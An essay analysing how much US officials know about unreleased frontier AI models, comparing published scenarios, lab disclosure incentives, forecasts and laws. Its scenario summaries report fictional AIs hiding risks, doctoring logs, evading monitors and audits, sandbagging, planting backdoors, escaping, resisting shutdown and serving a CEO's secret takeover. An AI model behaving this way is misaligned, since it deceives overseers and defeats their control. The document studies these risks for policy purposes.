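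Officials had a warning by November 1, 1939, when the uranium committee reported to Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, but nobody had good evidence that one would work. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), even Enrico Fermi, who was leading the key experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. Without enriched uranium, scientists couldn't test whether a fast chain reaction could occur. The British report argued that it could, but most of the 28 months had passed before Bush saw the draft. He then briefed the President within three months of getting it and started the full effort within five.

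Sources disagree about how long Americans ignored the British. Aschenbrenner and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) date the British conclusion to March 1941, but Smyth dates the official report to July 15. The museum also supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about the uranium committee, reporting that its chairman, Lyman Briggs, locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to the other members. Bush and Conant nevertheless got a draft through a second channel, an American office in London, within days of July 11, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

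Aschenbrenner expects the government to move slowly and then "all at once", a pattern that fits the bomb project less well. According to a later chapter of the Atomic Archive history, a series of smaller decisions gradually committed the country to the project, and no single decision created it. Aschenbrenner also writes that even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project, but Vice President Wallace did know and sat on the small group that set its policy. His successor, Harry Truman, had been aware of the project as a senator but, as Smyth records, got the complete picture only on becoming president.

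The physicists of 1939 were also trying hard to get officials' attention. Fission research appeared openly in journals for about another year, so a skeptical official could ask any competent physicist to check the claim. It is harder to have an outsider check a report about an internal AI model, because the lab controls access to the evidence.

### Would there be anything to notice?

The most direct objection is that AGI won't arrive on Aschenbrenner's schedule. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (Lawfare, August 2024), Kannegieter argued that language models couldn't reason, since the best of them scored 43% on abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%. He also expected labs to run short of good training data, and thought models would be useless as independent researchers because they often generate false information.

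Progress since then, including OpenAI's gold-medal result in mathematics and Mythos Preview's simulated network attack, has resolved much of this. Aschenbrenner's predicted date for AGI hasn't arrived yet, but it matches the AI Futures Project's latest forecast.

Kannegieter's worry about false urgency is more convincing. He warns that leaders who think they have three years to win a race for survival could justify almost anything, as American leaders did during the Cold War. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reasonably replies that Aschenbrenner may well be wrong, but an unlikely danger can still deserve attention. That is a good argument for finding out what the labs have, but a weaker one for merging them into a government project before anyone has checked.

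Kannegieter also cited Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had said that the company's internal models were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. If that were always true, officials could learn most of what they needed from public products. By 2026, those products were a poor guide to what labs had internally, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview and Model 2 shows. Kannegieter acknowledged that he couldn't see inside the labs and asked them to publish any secret breakthroughs. An official choosing between his view and Aschenbrenner's in 2024 would have needed the same evidence from the labs.

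*Against Aschenbrenner* raises a different objection, that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. The series has had influence, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national project might work, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. He could answer that a forecast can affect events and still be correct, and that China would notice the leaps in AI without his help. Even so, the objection points to a weakness in treating awareness as a matter of belief, because officials can be persuaded by an essay that superintelligence is near without learning anything about the models that labs are using.

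### Which signals had appeared by late 2026?

The leaps in ability had arrived by December 2026, and Mythos Preview had given a frightening demonstration. The alarm was about hacking rather than biology, and an executive order in June 2026 set a classified threshold for models' cyber capabilities.

METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI's effect on research was also close to what Aschenbrenner had forecast for 2026/27. But none of the signals he lists would have revealed this. METR needed access to the company's staff and internal data to estimate it.

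Experts only partly agreed with each other. For example, they disputed how to convert Anthropic's productivity survey into a research speed-up. The $100 billion revenue milestone is hard to check because big tech companies sell much of their AI as part of cloud services and office software. There had been no public scandal over the discovery of Chinese spies inside a leading lab, which Aschenbrenner thought might finally force Congress to act.

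There was also no government AGI project. The New Atlantis described Stargate, the $500 billion data center plan that President Trump announced in January 2025, as a step toward one, but OpenAI, Oracle and two other companies had committed the money. The leading labs hadn't merged, and Congress hadn't appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner's forecast for the project runs until 2028.

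## What do officials know in other published scenarios?

In *AI 2027*, the government depends on one company, OpenBrain, for almost everything it knows about advanced AI. The government has better access in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project. This scenario keeps the 2027 dates but gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. By autumn, officials have staff inside all three companies, a legal right to copies of the models, and the authority to order tests.

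### A better-informed government

China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, as before, but this time the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the security teams of all three labs. The labs are competing for customers and investors, so they sell strong models that a lab with a safe lead might have kept for its own research. A hospital network uses one of these, NeuroMorph's Neuro-2, to update software that dispenses medication, and the model removes a safety check to make the system faster. Weeks later the system lets extra doses through and four intensive care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the logs that the model had identified the risk and not reported it to the engineers.

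After the deaths, the White House assigns more federal staff to oversight positions at each company. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires the labs to give the Energy Department the weights of their frontier models for national security evaluations. It also approves $1.5 billion for research on interpreting and controlling AI.

None of this warns officials about Agent-4. The news again comes from a whistleblower, who leaks the alignment researchers' memo to the *New York Times* on October 10, about ten days after it began to circulate. Officials have had a right to frontier weights since about June, yet nobody in government raises the alarm before the newspaper does. The scenario doesn't specify whether the Energy Department had received Agent-4 by then. If it had, evaluators working under a national security law might well have tested the model for hacking and weapons knowledge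 but not for hidden goals.

Better access does change what happens after the leak. In *AI 2027*, a committee listens to OpenBrain's staff and votes. Here, by contrast, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's best model, Elara-3, to test each other under the Energy Department's supervision. The companies must supply both models' complete memories and output logs, and the department runs isolated copies of each model. Within a week, the two AIs carry out hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise.

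The results are still ambiguous. Elara-3 correctly grows confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already altered its logs to remove the clearest evidence, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behavior. The Energy Department, CAISI and other experts pool their assessments and can conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The White House and selected congressional committees get the full report, and the public gets a redacted version. The President decides that this probability is high enough and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

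By then China already has a copy of Agent-4. The government has put people inside OpenBrain to prevent such a theft, but they fail because Agent-4 itself does much of the company's cybersecurity work. In early October it lets Chinese hackers take its weights, then covers their tracks. The hackers don't know they had help. In early November US intelligence notices that DeepCent's AI has improved enormously in less than two months, but Washington still doesn't know about the theft.

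The story changes several assumptions at once, so it doesn't isolate what a more competent government would achieve. The two main changes are to the closeness of the race and Agent-4's willingness to resist a shutdown. The story also makes alignment slightly easier, AI more persuasive and the government's reaction "somewhat more" competent. In his commentary, the author attributes much of the strong reaction to the release of powerful products, since job losses and the hospital deaths had already alarmed the public and officials. On that reading, officials learned at least as much because of rivalry between the labs as because of their own competence.

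Kokotajlo comments that the events feel a bit too fast and optimistic to him, although similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises. A commenter on the story doubts that four deaths would hold anyone's attention for more than a day, and guesses that it would take about 10,000 deaths to shift policy.

### Secrets kept by people inside the company

Frequent briefings don't help officials much if the person giving them is hiding something. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) returns to a single leading lab, OpenBrain, and makes its CEO the threat. In August 2027 he is briefing government officials every week and using the meetings to argue against oversight, warning that it would slow progress and help China.

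During the same month, he tells a copy of Agent-3 to retrain OpenBrain's models to secretly serve him. This copy never refuses a request and keeps no record of its conversations. It needs access to databases and computing clusters, and it needs certain monitors switched off. The CEO gets a few compliant employees to arrange this by telling them he is investigating insider threats, which is believable because the company recently discovered Chinese spies. When Agent-4 comes online, it appears to follow OpenBrain's official rules, but its real goal is to advance the CEO's interests.

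The government's later measures all come too late. The President creates an oversight committee and takes away the CEO's special access, but the models are already loyal to the CEO. In early 2028, suspicious rival executives get permission to have their own AIs audit Agent-5. It recognizes the tests and deceives the weaker AIs' tools, so the audit finds nothing wrong, and officials attribute the rivals' remaining doubts to envy. Later, the Pentagon fails to detect the backdoors that Agent-5 has put in code for autonomous weapons. Everyone eventually sees how powerful the CEO has become, but no official learns of the secret loyalty.

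There is little time to catch the CEO, who first discusses the idea with Agent-3 in July and gives the order in August. An inspection that began in the autumn would come after the work was finished. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends early transparency, followed by tamper-proof oversight of all staff before AIs can conceal their goals. It expects these measures to be much easier than preventing misalignment. Its team members put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over.

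The plot assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check what goals it has. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the tension between these assumptions and points out that an AI serving the CEO would look the same from outside as one exploiting him until it no longer needed to. Even the CEO, who is keeping the secret, can't be sure which kind of AI he has.

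The CEO in Kastner's scenario hides one fact about a project that officials know well, but in the older story *The Last Invention of Man*, the AI's existence is itself a secret. The story, published in Nautilus, is an excerpt from *Life 3.0* (2017) by MIT professor Max Tegmark. The Omega Team, a small group inside a technology company, builds an AI named Prometheus that is good at programming AI systems. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version has far exceeded their expectations. Their families think they are on a company retreat. Their CEO has warned them that governments would do virtually anything, including kidnapping, to stop the project or steal the code.

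The team deceives nearly everyone it deals with:

- It earns its first money by having Prometheus do online piecework through thousands of accounts in invented names, and stops at about $1 million a day to avoid attention.
- It launches a media company that supposedly buys its films from independent producers in remote places.
- It builds data centers through shell companies, and the people who run them don't know what the machines are computing.
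- It gives hired scientists research reports written by Prometheus and tells them that colleagues at other sites wrote them.

Some outsiders speculate that the media company has strong AI, and the team responds with a disinformation campaign. More than two years after the launch, no official in the story has found out. By the end, an alliance of organizations that the team controls has taken over most of what governments used to do.

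In this scenario, the public signals that Aschenbrenner expects to alert officials would mislead them. New inventions appear everywhere, but most of the companies selling them aren't publicly traded, so stock markets fall worldwide. An official watching share prices would conclude that something was wrong with the economy and wouldn't suspect superintelligence.

Secrecy on this scale works because the project starts tiny. The Omega Team begins with one server room, and within days it earns enough to stop asking its finance chief for money. By the time it needs large data centers, it can pay for them itself and hide who owns them. The leading labs of 2026 have large staffs, outside investors and conspicuous data centers, so they couldn't hide that they are building advanced AI. Kastner's story depends only on hiding what one particular model can do, which is much easier.

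### When the lab doesn't know either

In some scenarios, even the lab doesn't know what its model is doing, so officials couldn't find out by asking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a model called Sable, built by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematics. After an hour, Sable's reasoning has changed so much that the monitoring systems can no longer detect thoughts about escape. Galvanic had diligently checked its safety methods on earlier models, but the trick that should have raised an alarm "fails to fire," according to a passage from the book quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

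Sable also hides how capable it is. It solves a few of the problems but withholds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when the book came out, because the proof would attract too much attention. It arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen its plan in every future copy. In the morning the engineers, pleased with the results, carry out that training. Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies on the customers' networks coordinate, steal the model's weights and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips.

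This scenario has no awareness delay to measure, because Galvanic never makes the finding. If a law had required the company to report everything it knew about Sable's safety, the company would have honestly reported that all was well. To catch the problem, the government would have needed a better test than the company's own, and would have had to carry it out in the few days between the overnight run and the release.

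Governments barely appear in the study guide's account. Authorities arrest a researcher over a virus that Sable designed, and they understand what the virus does only after it has spread worldwide. Nothing shows them tracing it to Sable. Sable becomes superintelligent three years after leaving the lab. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the ending is their only real prediction, so the absence of officials isn't a forecast of how governments would behave. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, an answer on the book's website, they add that they chose an especially slow version. They could plausibly have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have left the authorities almost no time.

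The form a model's reasoning takes affects whether officials can read it. The book's Sable thinks in long lists of numbers. AI in Context's 40-minute video retelling has Sable reason in text, as current models do, to show that the danger doesn't depend on a major technical breakthrough. A lab can store written reasoning and give it to an inspector, though the inspector might not be able to trust it. In the story of the three rival labs, Elaris keeps its model's reasoning readable so that inspectors can examine it, until the summer, when the loss of efficiency becomes too large to ignore.

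Even when a lab cooperates and the agency testing its model is competent, both can miss the same problem. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five possible futures, one of which, "Diplomacy," centers on a government test. Around New Year 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, voluntarily gives CAISI its latest internal model. CAISI finds that the model could greatly speed up the development of dangerous pathogens if someone got around its safeguards. It asks for more time, and the company agrees to wait. In September, CAISI approves a staged release, and the product goes on sale as Nova.

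Neither organization knows that Nova has put backdoors into FrontierAI's systems while helping engineers secure them. After the release, a copy of Nova finds one of the backdoors and uses it to escape. It makes further copies, which collect about $140,000 through scams and theft. Researchers at a digital forensics nonprofit notice that the scam messages sound like Nova, and FrontierAI then shuts the copies down with help from US Cyber Command. CAISI's test found the danger it was looking for, but the backdoors were in FrontierAI's code, where a test of the model alone might never have detected them.

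In "Diplomacy," officials overlook published research as well as being unaware of secret work. In 2026 the most cautious American lab publishes research showing that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server. Experts are alarmed, but the papers are too technical to catch policymakers' attention. The labs' internal capabilities aren't widely known in the US and Chinese defense departments, which helps prevent both countries from setting up an efficient military program. Politicians take the research seriously only after Nova escapes, more than a year later.

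### Governments that keep the secret themselves

In other scenarios, some officials know a great deal and keep it secret. In "Arms Race," another of the five futures, the CIA and the National Security Agency get early access to the most advanced American models in 2025. In mid-2026, FrontierAI shows the National Security Council a model that has, by itself, found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The President then starts a secret joint project with the three leading labs. Only 200 company employees and officials know about it, and the companies lie to the rest of their staff.

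China quickly finds out about the project. The European Union learns of it through its own intelligence services, apparently less than a year after it began. The president of the European Commission hints at it in a speech, although the US government had denied that any such project existed. When China steals FrontierAI's model weights in 2027, American officials soon discover the breach but don't tell the public or, it seems, their allies. Congress holds hearings on the project, but officials and company executives give it very little information.

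The government in "Take-off," a third future, has close ties to AI companies but is less well informed. FrontierAI gives regular demonstrations, and by late 2026 government officials sit on the boards of AI companies. In 2027 the company stops releasing its best model, and its leaders spend more and more time in classified meetings, where officials worry mainly about Chinese open-source models. Inside the company, a small team suspects that the AIs are only pretending to be aligned. Executives dismiss the suspicion, and researchers who ask questions get poor performance reviews or delayed security clearances. The government ignores a rival lab that urges it to slow development.

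By 2028 FrontierAI has capabilities that most government departments have never seen. The President, who doesn't fully trust the company's CEO, asks FrontierAI to put its internal model, Pantheon, on sale in return for government contracts and fewer legal obstacles. This is an unusual way for a government to learn what a lab has, because everyone else finds out at the same time and the government gives up any head start. It also doesn't show whether the model is aligned. The CEO resists until Pantheon persuades him to agree, and in one of the two endings most of the world's advanced AIs turn out to have been misaligned all along.

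At the end of the story of the three rival labs, in December 2027, Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart offer to divide the universe with Elara-3. American officials learn of the offer because Elara-3 happens to be honest and reports the whole conversation to the White House. They accept the deal and hide it from everyone below the highest levels of government. The Chinese model tells its own government about the accompanying arms control treaty but not the rest of the deal, and Chinese leaders discover too late that it has betrayed them.

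### Scenarios that leave the question out

The remaining two futures from Özcan and colleagues contain almost nothing about what officials know. In "The Plateau," progress slows and attention shifts to smaller models that anyone can run, so hidden models matter less. In one ending, FrontierAI makes a breakthrough, and policymakers hear of it but treat it as an isolated success. In "Big AI," a few American companies dominate the market. They use AI agents internally to speed up their research by 50%, but the scenario doesn't mention anyone in government knowing this. Officials worry about the power the companies get from products that the economy can't do without.

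Anthropic's *2028* (2026) doesn't mention whether US officials learn about models before their release. This omission is more surprising, because Anthropic has unreleased models of its own. The company published the paper in May, a month after announcing Mythos Preview. *2028* describes one future in which American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and another in which the two countries are nearly level. The difference comes from export controls on chips and from how well the United States stops Chinese companies from copying American models.

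Anthropic assumes that if a Chinese lab had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it. It doesn't say who in Washington would get the equivalent access to an American model, or when. It proposes that labs share technical information with the US government about Chinese attempts to copy their models, but this information would be about attackers rather than the labs' own progress. Anthropic wrote the paper to argue for a policy on China, so it may have left out Washington's access only because it considered that a separate subject.

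### The scenarios side by side

The table covers what officials know about unreleased models and about the labs' own knowledge of those models' safety. "Not stated" means the story doesn't include this information.

| Scenario | Who knows | What they know | Channel | Delay | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | White House, Defense Department and a few dozen cleared officials | What Agent-2 and Agent-3 can do | Company briefings | One to two months | Doubts about alignment, until a leak |
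| *Situational Awareness* | Officials and the public together | That AI is close to human level | Products, demonstrations, markets | Not stated | Most facts about unreleased models |
| Three rival labs | White House, Energy Department, CAISI, some of Congress | That Agent-4 is probably misaligned | Leak, then a government test | About ten days from memo to leak | China's theft of Agent-4, for at least a month |
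| CEO takeover | Officials in weekly briefings | That AI is advancing very fast | Company briefings | Not stated | The models' loyalty to the CEO, permanently |
| Omega Team | No official | Nothing | None | More than two years, with no discovery | That the AI exists |
| Sable | No official, and not the lab | Nothing about its plans | None | No discovery shown | Sable's goals and full abilities |
| "Diplomacy" | CAISI, then the President | What the model can do in biology and other sciences | Voluntary test | Not stated, but about nine months before release | Backdoors, for months |
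| "Arms Race" | Security agencies and a silo of 200 | Hacking ability and the secret project | Early access, demonstration | Not stated for the US, under a year for the EU | The project, from Congress, allies and the public |
| "Take-off" | President and security officials | General capabilities | Demonstrations, classified meetings | Not stated | The internal model, from most departments, and its true goals |
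| "The Plateau" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Big AI" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's two futures | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Officials who learn anything early usually learn what a model can do, especially how well it can hack. A lab can demonstrate hacking in a meeting, and security agencies have an obvious use for it. Evidence that a model is unsafe reaches officials through a leak, through outside researchers after an escape, or not at all. No lab in these stories files a legally required report about an unreleased model before something has gone wrong, and the one law that gives officials the weights is passed after four deaths. The scenarios aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests. The AI Futures Project published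 three of them. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published the five futures, sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including AI 2027, and Juijn, who co-wrote the five futures, gave feedback on both of the later AI Futures Project stories.

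## Why would a lab tell the government, and why might it not?

In most of the scenarios, officials learn about unreleased models only because a company decides to tell them. *AI 2027* explains OpenBrain's decision in one sentence and a footnote, though much of what officials know in that scenario depends on the decision.

### The case for telling the White House

The explanation comes in February 2027, when OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to officials. It has four premises:

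- The executive branch can stop the company.
- Congress and the courts can't.
- If the company says nothing, the executive branch may find out anyway and be displeased.
- The White House can help a company it likes by cutting red tape, improving security, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down competitors.

OpenBrain might hide a model from the executive as readily as disclose it, because only the executive has the power to take it away. That power is a reason to tell only if officials would probably find out anyway, and would then treat the company more harshly than if it had come forward. AI 2027 suggests as much when it mentions officials' displeasure, but it doesn't consider that they might also stop a company that came forward.

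The weakness of Congress and the courts explains why OpenBrain tells nobody except the White House, but it gives little reason to think the company should tell the White House at all.

A lab could have reason to tell officials about its progress even if they would never have found out, because they might help it. In the story, OpenBrain gets this help. In July, rival companies push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because it already has enough support from the President. In August, the White House draws up a plan to seize the rivals' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President powers over private industry. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

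It is less clear that officials would find out by themselves. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI, points out that US agencies can't constitutionally spy on American companies. A former lab researcher told them that labs try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. But a single employee can reveal a secret, and in AI 2027 somebody leaks the memo about Agent-4 within about a month. The prospect of help is probably a stronger reason for a lab to tell the government than the fear of discovery, at least until the lab has something alarming to hide.

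### What a lab risks by telling

If a lab shows the government a powerful model, the government might take control of the model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says the US government may seek more control over AI as it becomes more aware of the security implications. In AI 2027, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive in October and backs off only after employees protest.

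Officials could also delay a release or restrict who may use a model. Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026 made this risk more concrete. Even a short delay hurts a lab when a competitor is two months behind. Politicians might also gain by acting against an unpopular company. In AI 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain by July 2027.

Each person who hears about a model could tell competitors, who would benefit from knowing that something is possible even without learning how it works.

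Finally, telling officials about a safety problem invites questions. An official who hears that staff doubt a model's honesty can ask for the evidence, demand a pause in the meantime, and ask again a month later.

### Telling officials only what helps

A lab can get many of the benefits of telling the government, with fewer of the risks, by choosing what to report. Labs that do this usually show officials what a model can do and play down doubts about its safety, because capabilities attract contracts and protection while doubts may lead to delay. In AI 2027, for example, OpenBrain reassures the President about alignment without mentioning that the check of Agent-3 was inconclusive.

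A lab can benefit from telling the government about some dangers. If terrorists could misuse a model or China might steal it, the lab has a good reason to keep the model private and ask for help with security. But evidence that the model deceives its developers is a reason to stop using it. A lab can therefore seem open about danger while leaving out the findings that would slow its research.

A lab can leave officials unaware of internal disagreement about safety without lying to them. The general attitude at OpenBrain is that its alignment methods seem to work well enough and that "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers." Executives who think this way may not believe they have a safety problem to report. They can sincerely pass on the majority view and leave out the disagreement, which officials would discover only by talking to the alignment team themselves.

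A company's published commitments can let it decide what to tell the government and when. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's safety policy a score of 25% for sharing information with other companies and governments. The policy mentions several ways of working with outsiders but doesn't specify what the company would share or when.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

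In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo gives a more cynical reason for telling the President. If a company hasn't told him about its progress and an employee blows the whistle, he might shut the project down. If the company has already told him and asked for help against China, his first thought will be that the whistleblower is a traitor, and the White House could then help suppress or discredit the leak.

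On this account, an early briefing about capabilities could make a president less receptive to later evidence about safety. In AI 2027, by contrast, the White House has known about OpenBrain's models for months and still tightens its control after the leak.

Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a new capability existing and the public hearing about it. He expects leaders of an AGI project to extend this period while they use the system to automate their research, because they will fear a public backlash and harder competition, and may privately fear being shut down. He also expects secrecy to get easier as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know.

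As a result, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest models are aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They might have to judge whether a well-behaved model is only pretending to be aligned, or decide whether to accept a weaker one whose thoughts are easier to monitor. The President lacks the expertise to evaluate the company's safety argument, and the White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because they could leak.

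Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is that this group trusts a misaligned model. If the model is aligned, its controllers could use it to take over the government. Even well-meaning people might be tempted to misuse it, for example if they feared going on trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

He used to worry that openness would intensify the race, but now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway and that China will find out regardless. He wants companies to:

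- publish the test results of their best internal models;
- publish their argument that these models are safe, and let employees criticize it without prior approval;
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use.

Under Kokotajlo's recommendations, the models' weights would stay secret. He estimates that following the recommendations would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the safety argument, though he is less confident in them than in his diagnosis of the problem.

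A commenter on the essay objects that a company that faithfully informed the President would be giving him its power, since he could nationalize the project or quietly subvert any democratic process set up to govern it. This is a good objection to briefing only the White House. It is weaker against Kokotajlo's plan, under which thousands of outsiders would know enough to protest, though the commenter also doubts that a public process would survive.

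### The security reply

The Harrises interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months and concluded that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. Security professionals told them that China could wait until a lab was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, sabotage the lab and finish the work on its own. If so, each additional person who knows how the best models work is another possible source for China.

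They argue for tighter security but still want officials to be informed. They complain that the US government lacks a clear picture of models trained on American soil, and that China may at times know more about OpenAI's advances than the US government does. They also want oversight similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. Kokotajlo also worries about a small group having unchecked power, but he would let far more outsiders see what that group is doing.

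Kokotajlo infers from the presence of Chinese spies that secrecy mostly keeps the American public uninformed, while the Harrises infer that labs need much better security. They disagree mainly about whether labs can shut the spies out soon enough, and the Harrises expect some of the necessary changes to take years. Until then, Kokotajlo is probably right that publishing what a model can do would tell China little it didn't already know. His plan to give 10,000 researchers access is harder to reconcile with the Harrises' concerns, since some of those researchers could also be spies.

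Poor security also gives a lab a reason to keep things from the government. A former executive at the Defense Department's innovation unit told the Harrises that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, there would be "a significant appetite to shut this all down." He meant moving the riskiest research out of such companies. A former OpenAI researcher, by contrast, guessed that the company's leaders expect a mild penalty at most. If the researcher is right, labs fear the executive branch less than AI 2027 assumes and have less reason to keep it happy. Both opinions are anonymous, and people willing to talk to investigators may be unusually critical of their employers.

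### What tabletop exercises can show

The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 sessions of the tabletop exercise that informed *AI 2027*. Each session takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from leading labs, congressional staffers and journalists. Most sessions end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take power.

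These results suggest that informed players can find an inattentive government believable. They provide almost no evidence about why a lab would brief officials, because the exercise starts after OpenBrain has presented Agent-2 to them. This starting point also reflects the AI Futures Project's view that major government intervention is unlikely before a company automates research engineering.

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, runs exercises in which players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee and advise the President on how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of one scenario. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

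The players had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to understand AI developments at home and abroad. They often favored investing in AI and relaxing energy regulations, and they discussed giving labs sensitive or even classified data. This fits AI 2027's premise that a lab can get help by telling the government. But the players had just heard about the Chinese program, which may have made them more willing to help. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China, so a lab couldn't count on every official's support.

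RAND's organizers decided in advance that the company would come forward, so this exercise doesn't test that choice either. An exercise that did test it would still have trouble reproducing the risks a real executive faces, such as a fall in the company's share price or the loss of control over its best model.

The organizers' other assumptions also limit what can happen. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that each half-hour round of the AI 2027 exercise covers a few months, and that AI improves at the pace the scenario forecasts. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The players' choices can show how people might respond to such rapid progress, but not whether it will happen. Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness."

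### How likely is a government takeover?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants did try to predict who would build the first AI able to make leading algorithm research teams ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model.

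Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. They first made their own estimates, then saw data on 35 past American innovations and one another's reasoning. After a discussion, they could revise their estimates.

On average, they gave a 34% chance of a government-led project. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideally informed forecaster, and these ranges averaged 11% to 61%. The 34% breaks down as follows:

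| Type of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led group of labs | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government lab | 4% |
| Nationalized company | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

The two most coercive options, nationalization and legal compulsion, add up to only 7%. That might reassure a lab that fears being seized, but the nationalization figure covers only takeovers during development. Two participants thought a takeover was more likely after training, once officials had seen impressive results, so a lab would worry about this when deciding whether to demonstrate a finished model.

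The 34% also isn't the chance that officials are well informed. Even if the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could stop it, the project wouldn't count as government-led unless the government also acquired the model. One participant thought the government was probably well aware of progress inside American companies, while others thought it might not realize that a particular training run was about to reach the threshold.

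Some of their comments support AI 2027's account of why a lab would cooperate. Companies might want government money, legal protection and a say in safety precautions, or fear harsher treatment later if they refused.

Eleven people are too few to settle the question, and the discussion changed few minds. The historical data didn't settle it either, because the government led 78% of the megaprojects in the data but only 23% of the AI developments, and the answer depends on which of these advanced AI resembles.

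### Is the politics of AI 2027 believable?

AI 2027 may be wrong to dismiss Congress. Kokotajlo's own essay notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, which suggests that Congress can be a serious threat. OpenBrain has less to fear because it depends less on public money. Still, in the story, AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 by October 2027, while unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. If the disruption were more visible, Congress might act well before the leak.

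AI 2027 doesn't explain why no congressional committee demands answers in July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI. Congress probably couldn't pass a major law in the few months between the release of Agent-3-mini and the committee's vote, but it can ask questions much faster, and in the story it issues subpoenas soon after the leak.

The plot is also convenient for the leading lab, since the President protects it from regulation and plans to give it rivals' computers. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) criticizes stories of an AGI arms race in general, without naming AI 2027. It argues that these stories make developers look like strategic assets, justify aggressive investment and help companies shape policy to entrench their control. Its doubts about whether AGI is feasible look weaker after the progress of 2026, but its political criticism doesn't depend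 on them.

Vice President JD Vance gave some support to that criticism when he told the journalist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He didn't rule out a pause, and his answer doesn't prove that the story persuaded him, since American politicians were worried about competition with China long before 2025.

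Kokotajlo answers the charge of advocacy by saying that the story depicts what he expects rather than what he wants, and he has described its government as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists. This is a fair reply, but it shows that OpenBrain's openness depends heavily on a friendly White House. A more skeptical government would be more likely to respond to a briefing with restrictions, so a lab would have more reason to keep quiet.

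## What must a lab disclose by law about models it has not released?

The law may require a lab to report on a model it would rather keep secret. *AI 2027* includes no disclosure law, and when it came out in April 2025, no US state had passed one for frontier models. California passed one that September. In December 2026, labs still had no federal duty to report an unreleased model, but California required some reports, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

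### The federal order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section gave several agencies 60 days to set up a test for frontier models and a voluntary framework for sharing them.

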